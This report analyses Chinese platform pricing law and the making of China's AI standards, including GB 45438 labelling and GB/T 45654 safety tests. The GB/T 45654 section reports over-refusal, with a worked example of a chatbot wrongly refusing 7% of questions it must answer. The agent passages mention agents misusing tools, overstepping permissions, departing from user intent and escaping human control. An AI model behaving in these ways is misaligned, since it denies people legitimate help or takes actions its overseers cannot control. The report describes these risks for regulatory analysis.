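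Since 15 October 2025, the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has banned platforms from forcing sellers to sell below cost. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) explains that the ban revives a prohibition China dropped in 2017, now aimed at e-commerce platforms that can influence sellers' prices, for example through an algorithm. Fines above 500,000 yuan are for serious cases. The revised law also bars large companies of any kind from imposing unreasonable payment terms on small suppliers.

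The Price Law is the exception among the routes that carry smaller fines, because its fine could be large where a regulator can calculate the illegal gains. Article 40 of the National People's Congress' *Pricing Law of the People's Republic of China* (1997) ties the fine to those gains, which were already difficult to calculate in the Trip.com case.

SAMR wants higher penalties. At a government briefing on 20 September 2026, Zhu Jianqiao, the head of SAMR's online trade department, promised faster work on amending the E-commerce Law. The changes would add percentage-based fines and the power to suspend part of a company's business, People's Daily reported. Depending on the percentage, a case without proof of dominance could then cost a platform almost as much as an antitrust case.

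### Enforcement since April 2026

No fine under the pricing rules has become public since they took effect. The agencies have relied on warnings and instructions:

- In April the three agencies held a compliance meeting with platforms and told them to correct pricing problems at once, 环球网 reported.
- On 16 June, before the "618" shopping festival, SAMR told the large platforms to publish their dynamic pricing rules and avoid false price cuts, according to IT之家's *市场监管总局发布“618”合规提示* (2026).
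- In July Beijing's market regulator published a second list of problems with platform promotions, including false advertising and unclear rules, and demanded corrections, 经济日报 reported.

This is consistent with Article 26, under which a company escapes punishment for a minor violation if it corrects the problem promptly and causes no harm. But it also means that no published decision yet explains what counts as "the same transaction conditions" or how prominent a notice must be.

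In the first half of 2026, SAMR took 3.597 billion yuan in fines and confiscated gains from seven platforms, including Pinduoduo, Meituan and JD.com. 新京报 reports that the platforms had allowed "ghost takeaways", food sellers without proper licences, to trade. The cases did not involve pricing algorithms, although this much larger figure sometimes appears next to these measures.

### The campaign against involution

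The pricing rules are part of the leadership's campaign against involution, of which the food delivery price war is the clearest case. Three platforms increased their marketing spending by a combined 156.8 billion yuan in the last nine months of 2025, according to CCTV's *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026). The price war cost them about 173 billion yuan in profit over the year, as much as the whole industry earned in five years at its peak.

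Restaurants paid for part of platforms' promotions. In March 2026 Beijing's regulator described a restaurant that received 1.25 yuan for a portion of dumplings that sold for 18 yuan. A restaurant owner told People's Daily's overseas edition that a platform had put his 28-yuan pork set into a promotion. He received 9.9 yuan for a meal that cost him 15.8 yuan to make, and lost more than 5,000 yuan on about 1,000 orders. Some platforms could change a restaurant's prices without asking because the restaurant had signed a contract letting them run its online shop.

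SAMR set out its programme for 2026 to 2030 at the September briefing. Shu Wei, a deputy director, said companies could not win the future through price wars, and he wanted them to compete on quality. SAMR plans to investigate the costs and inspect the prices of companies that lead "malicious" low-price competition, revise the rules on dumping, and spot-check unusually cheap products more often. It also listed the pricing rules among its tools.

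Changes to the Price Law would give the campaign a firmer legal basis. The current ban on predatory pricing covers only goods and applies only to the seller, according to experts cited in China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* (2025). The draft would extend the ban to services and make platforms liable for the pricing rules they set. The State Council approved an amendment in principle on 16 October 2026 and sent it to the national legislature, 钛媒体 reported.

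### Will consumers pay more?

An obvious objection is that consumers benefit from price wars. Much of the delivery platforms' spending lowered meal prices, so ending the subsidies should make meals more expensive, at least for a while.

Officials reply that the low prices are partly an illusion. A SAMR official told People's Daily that merchants forced into loss-making promotions cut costs and quality to survive. Zhang Jun, dean of economics at Fudan University, made the same argument to CCTV about cheap or free milk tea. The argument is plausible, but the figures offered for it are weak evidence. SAMR received 505,000 complaints about food delivery in 2025, 14.1% more than the year before, and nearly 52% concerned food safety. However, the number of orders may also have grown, and the total does not separate discounted meals from others.

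The reply is more convincing for forced discounts than for voluntary ones. If a restaurant is forced to pay for a promotion, the customer's saving comes out of the restaurant's income, and the restaurant may close or raise its other prices. If a rich platform funds the discounts itself, stopping it protects consumers only if it would otherwise drive out rivals and raise prices later. This is why Article 14 applies only when the platform has that purpose.

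The ban on hidden personal pricing has a similar drawback. Jiao Haitao (2025) argues in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径* that such pricing can let people with less to spend buy things they could not otherwise afford. If the hotel platform replaces its prices of 400 and 460 yuan with a single price of 430, the user who was quoted 460 saves 30 yuan, and the user who was quoted 400 pays 30 more or does not book. Jiao therefore opposes a blanket ban under antitrust law and looks to consumer law for transparency and an opt-out.

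Wang Xiaoye (2026), in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, accepts that personal pricing can widen the market but regards it as a systematic way of taking money from people who know less than the seller. In Wang's view, fair dealing matters even when total welfare rises. Article 15 leaves some room for personal prices that the customer knows about, so it is closer to Jiao's position than its reputation as a ban suggests.

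SAMR published a separate set of ten draft rules for food delivery on 17 June 2026, which may lead to better evidence on subsidies. The rules would bar platforms from using large, long-running subsidies to shut out competitors and from making restaurants or couriers bear the cost. Platforms would also have to publish the amount and source of the subsidies and a report on the results.

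## How do SAC and its committees make AI standards, and who decides what they say?

SAC decides which national standards China will write and releases the finished texts. But most of what the AI safety standards require comes from the CAC, from a cybersecurity committee called TC260, and from the institutes and companies that draft them.

### From proposal to release

The Standardization Law and SAMR's rules under it take a national standard through six steps.

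1. **Proposal.** Companies, associations and citizens can suggest a standard. For a mandatory one, the government department in charge of the field makes the formal proposal.
2. **Project approval.** SAC checks that the standard is needed and doesn't duplicate another, then adds it to the national plan. A mandatory standard must also concern health, safety, national security, the environment or basic economic and social management.
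3. **Drafting.** A group of institutes, companies and universities writes the text.
4. **Public comment.** The draft is normally open for at least 60 days.
5. **Review.** A technical committee votes on a recommended standard. At least three quarters of its members must vote, two thirds of the voters must approve, and no more than a quarter may object.
6. **Release.** SAC checks the procedure and the fit with other standards, gives the text a number and publishes it.

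SAC itself therefore makes decisions at the second and sixth steps, where it can refuse a project or send a text back. It has less control over mandatory standards than over recommended ones, because its committees draft and review recommended standards, while the responsible department organises the drafting, consultation and review of mandatory ones. For AI safety, that department is usually the CAC.

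### Which documents are binding

| Type | Who issues it | Legal force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB | SAMR and SAC | Mandatory | GB 45438-2025, labelling of AI-generated content |
| GB/T | SAMR and SAC | Recommended | GB/T 45654-2025, safety of generative AI services |
| GB/Z | SAMR and SAC | Guidance only | GB/Z 185-2026, connections between AI agents |
| TC260 technical document or practice guide | TC260 | None of its own | TC260-003 (2024), the forerunner of GB/T 45654 |

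TC260 can move faster by publishing its own documents, which don't have to go through SAC's approval process. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes a guide that TC260 adopted on 28 August 2025, four days before the labelling standard took effect. The guide explains how to put the required hidden label into JPEG, PNG and other image files.

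A recommended standard can become close to compulsory when a regulator uses it as a test. Under the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI, a public chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a safety assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch. The introduction to GB/T 45654 lists support for this filing process as one of the standard's purposes. A company may in theory show by other means that its service is safe, but it would have to persuade an official who can check the service against the standard's pass marks. Failing to meet the standard is not itself an offence, but it may prevent the company from launching.

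### The committees

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, belongs to SAC's system, but the CAC guides its work and senior CAC officials have chaired it. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under MIIT.

TC260's ninth working group, which handles AI safety, met at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on 18 July 2026 to discuss national standards and safety rules for particular industries. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reported that drafts in six areas were close to being released for public comment.

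Another committee, the AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee (TC28/SC42), handles most standards on AI terminology, performance and interoperability. It is the Chinese counterpart of the international AI committee run jointly by ISO and IEC. CESI also provides the Chinese subcommittee's secretariat.

MIIT set up its own AI standards committee in late 2024. The committee prepares industry standards, which MIIT approves itself and files with SAC. Its work overlaps with that of the national committees. MIIT's seventh batch of proposed industry standards for 2026 included standards on AI safety governance, AI agent interfaces, and security for the model context protocol, a common way to connect a model to outside tools, according to DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026).

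SAC does not appear to have created a separate national AI committee in 2026. Fujian formed a provincial one with 45 members on 5 August, according to 东南网's *省人工智能标准化技术委员会成立* (2026). It will work on areas such as AI in manufacturing and education, and it has no say over national standards.

### GB 45438: labelling AI-generated content

SAMR and SAC issued the standard GB 45438 on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September. The standard supplies the technical detail for the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued on 7 March. Those four agencies also enforce the Measures through their own systems. SAMR is not one of them, although its name is on the cover of the standard.

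The text of GB 45438 requires two kinds of label. People can see or hear the first kind:

- **Text** carries words such as "AI生成" (AI-generated) at the start, the end or a suitable place in the middle. A small "AI" mark is also enough.
- **Images** carry words at an edge or corner, at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. On an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels, the characters must be at least 50 pixels high.
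- **Audio** carries a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".
- **Video** carries words in the opening frames for at least two seconds, with the same 5% minimum.

The second kind of label is hidden in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. A field named "AIGC" records who generated the file and gives it a unique number. It also records the platform that distributed it, with a second number. A status code of 1 means the content is AI-generated, 2 means it may be, and 3 means someone suspects it is.

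Suppose a user posts an AI-generated picture on a social network. The image generator has written code 1 into the file's metadata, so the network can detect the code, warn viewers and add its own name and number. If the user posts a screenshot instead, the metadata is gone, and the network has to rely on the user's declaration (code 2) or its own detection software (code 3).

The hidden label is therefore easy to lose. A digital watermark inside the image would be harder to remove, but the standard permits watermarks without requiring them. The two fields that can hold a digital signature to protect against tampering are also optional. The Measures forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously, but the authorities can enforce this only if they can find out who did it.

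### GB/T 45654: safety of generative AI services

The second standard began as a TC260 document, TC260-003. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, dates that document to 29 February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) dates the draft national standard to 17 May 2024. SAMR and SAC issued the final text on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, 20 months after TC260-003.

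The final text, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025, English translation), lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

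The first controls cover training data. A developer must check a sample from each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must check again after collection. It also needs consent to use personal information, and must let users stop what they type from being used for training, through an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

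The developer then builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The developer chooses how to distribute the remaining 870 or more. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it must not refuse.

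The table applies the standard's main numerical tests to a hypothetical chatbot that handles only text.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Chatbot's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks | 3,870 items (96.75%) | Pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks | 98.3% | Pass |
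| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks | 938 answers (93.8%) | Pass |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks | 929 answers (92.9%) | Pass |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) | Pass |
| Questions it must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 21 refused (7%) | Fail |

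The chatbot fails the output assessment because the standard requires every result in that part to be satisfactory. Its developer might loosen the filter so that the chatbot wrongly refuses only 14 questions, or 4.7%. But if the same change cuts correct refusals from 288 to 283, the chatbot refuses only 94.3% of the questions it must refuse and fails that test instead. To pass both tests, the developer has to make the model better at distinguishing questions it must refuse from those it should answer.

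A general-purpose model must answer certain questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics, without producing the prohibited content. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

These tests have two weaknesses. The developer writes its own questions and could make them easy, although an official or outside assessor can also test the service. The 90% pass mark also applies to all the risks together. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gets all 25 wrong loses only 2.5 percentage points and can still pass.

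Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, finds the final version more detailed than the 2024 draft on matters such as copyright and personal data. But in its introduction to the translation, the center questions whether the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so fast.

### Agents and severe risks

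GB/T 45654 was designed for services that produce content. AI agents also take actions, such as opening files, sending messages or buying things, and two projects from 2026 deal with those actions.

SAMR announced GB/Z 185, a series of seven documents on connecting AI agents, on 26 June. They cover how an agent identifies itself, describes what it can do, finds other agents, exchanges messages with them and calls outside tools. SAMR expects companies to save development work by reusing common components, according to 钛媒体's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*. The GB/Z prefix marks the series as guidance, although news reports call it a national standard.

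The other project is a mandatory standard on the basic safety of agent applications offered to the public. SAC approved the plan for it in July. The standard is meant to address risks including leaks of information, loss of control over an agent's permissions, misuse of tools, and agents that depart from what the user intended. 人民邮电报's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety. It is still only a plan, and drafters of mandatory standards usually have up to two years to submit a final text.

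None of these standards has a separate test for the most severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. If a chatbot gave instructions for making a pathogen, the answer would probably count as a failure under one of GB/T 45654's broader headings, such as danger to people's health, but it would count the same as an insulting remark about someone's age.

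TC260 discusses severe risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which it first published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The framework covers the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and people losing control of advanced systems. It is a policy document that lists risks and suggests responses. It isn't a standard, so it has no GB number and contains no test for companies to pass.

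### China's role in international AI standards

China leads 78 international AI standards projects, according to the latest figures from SAMR, which it gave at a briefing on 24 November 2026 (王, 2026, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*). Of these, 29 are foundational and cover subjects such as data governance, human-machine interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular industries, including smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 Chinese technical bodies work on them.

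In ISO and IEC, a country "leads" a project when its national member (SAC, for China) proposes it and supplies the expert who manages the drafting. The project starts only if enough other members vote for it and several agree to take part. The finished draft needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A project leader can shape the first draft and how comments are handled, but cannot adopt a text that other countries oppose.

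Leading a project can still have effects abroad. CESI's vice president, Fan Kefeng, gave the example of ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on data quality for AI. He said EU bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for checking whether AI systems comply with the rules (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). He did not name the bodies, so it is hard to judge how much weight they give it.

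Official counts of AI standards are easy to mix up, especially because the number 78 appears twice.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | SAMR, November 2026 | International projects, 29 foundational and 49 industry-specific |
| 78 | SAMR, November 2026 | Chinese national AI standards that it is having translated into 12 languages |
| Nearly 200 | MIIT, August 2026 | "Key AI standards" completed |
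| More than 40 | SAC, June 2026 | National AI standards issued since the start of 2025 |

MIIT's figure of nearly 200 standards came from a vice minister, Xin Guobin, who gave no breakdown in 新华社's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026). It probably includes MIIT's own industry standards and covers a longer period than SAC's figure of more than 40, which comes from 钛媒体's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*. SAC's standards include tests for AI servers, a series on large models, and a grading system meant to expose devices that sellers falsely market as intelligent.

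### Who settles the content?

The CAC has the strongest claim to deciding what safety standards say. Its party-side office, which shares the CAC's staff, proposed and administers the labelling standard, GB 45438. The CAC will also administer the mandatory agent standard. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) credits TC260 and SAMR with finalising the labelling standard. That is compatible with the CAC's role, because a department can ask a technical committee to draft and review a standard.

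The list of political risks in GB/T 45654 closely follows the bans in the CAC's 2023 rules, so the drafters had little freedom over what counts as prohibited content. They had more freedom over how to measure it. TC260 had already set the main thresholds in TC260-003, including 96% and 98% for training data and 90% for answers, before SAC released the standard, and the formal process left them unchanged.

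Companies were well placed to influence those details. Of the 41 organisations that GB/T 45654 names as drafters, 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which have to meet the standard. CESI is first on the list and CNCERT, a technical centre under the CAC, is second. For the agent interconnection series, CESI led more than 70 organisations, and the security company 360 worked on three of the seven parts, according to 紫牛新闻's *首个智能体互联国家标准发布，360深度参与标准制定* (2026). Such lists show who took part but not whose views prevailed, and a company has good reason to advertise its role.

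MIIT influences most of these texts indirectly, through CESI, which belongs to it and plays a leading role in them. But CESI is also TC260's secretariat, and in that role it works to the CAC's priorities as well. MIIT has more say over industry standards.

SAC influences standards mainly through which projects it chooses and how binding the resulting standards are. Liu Hongsheng, who runs its department for technical standards, said at a press conference on 5 February 2026 that standards should be mandatory whenever possible where health, safety or the environment is at stake. SAC would also make important recommended standards mandatory, according to the transcript. The agent standard fits this policy, though the CAC's wish for binding rules would explain it equally well.

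### What Tian Shihong and Deng Zhiyong wanted

According to SESEC, Tian's priorities as head of SAC were the reform behind the 2017 Standardization Law and making Chinese standardisation more international. Neither was specific to AI.

Deng has presented standards chiefly as a tool of industrial policy. In January 2025 he met European companies to discuss using standardisation to keep foreign investment stable. At the February 2026 press conference he argued that high quality depends on high standards, and linked them to stronger supply chains and a modern industrial system. He did not mention AI in his own remarks, but Liu did when he reported that China had led 285 ISO and IEC standards published in 2025, 26.7% more than the year before, and had made 505 new proposals in fields including AI.
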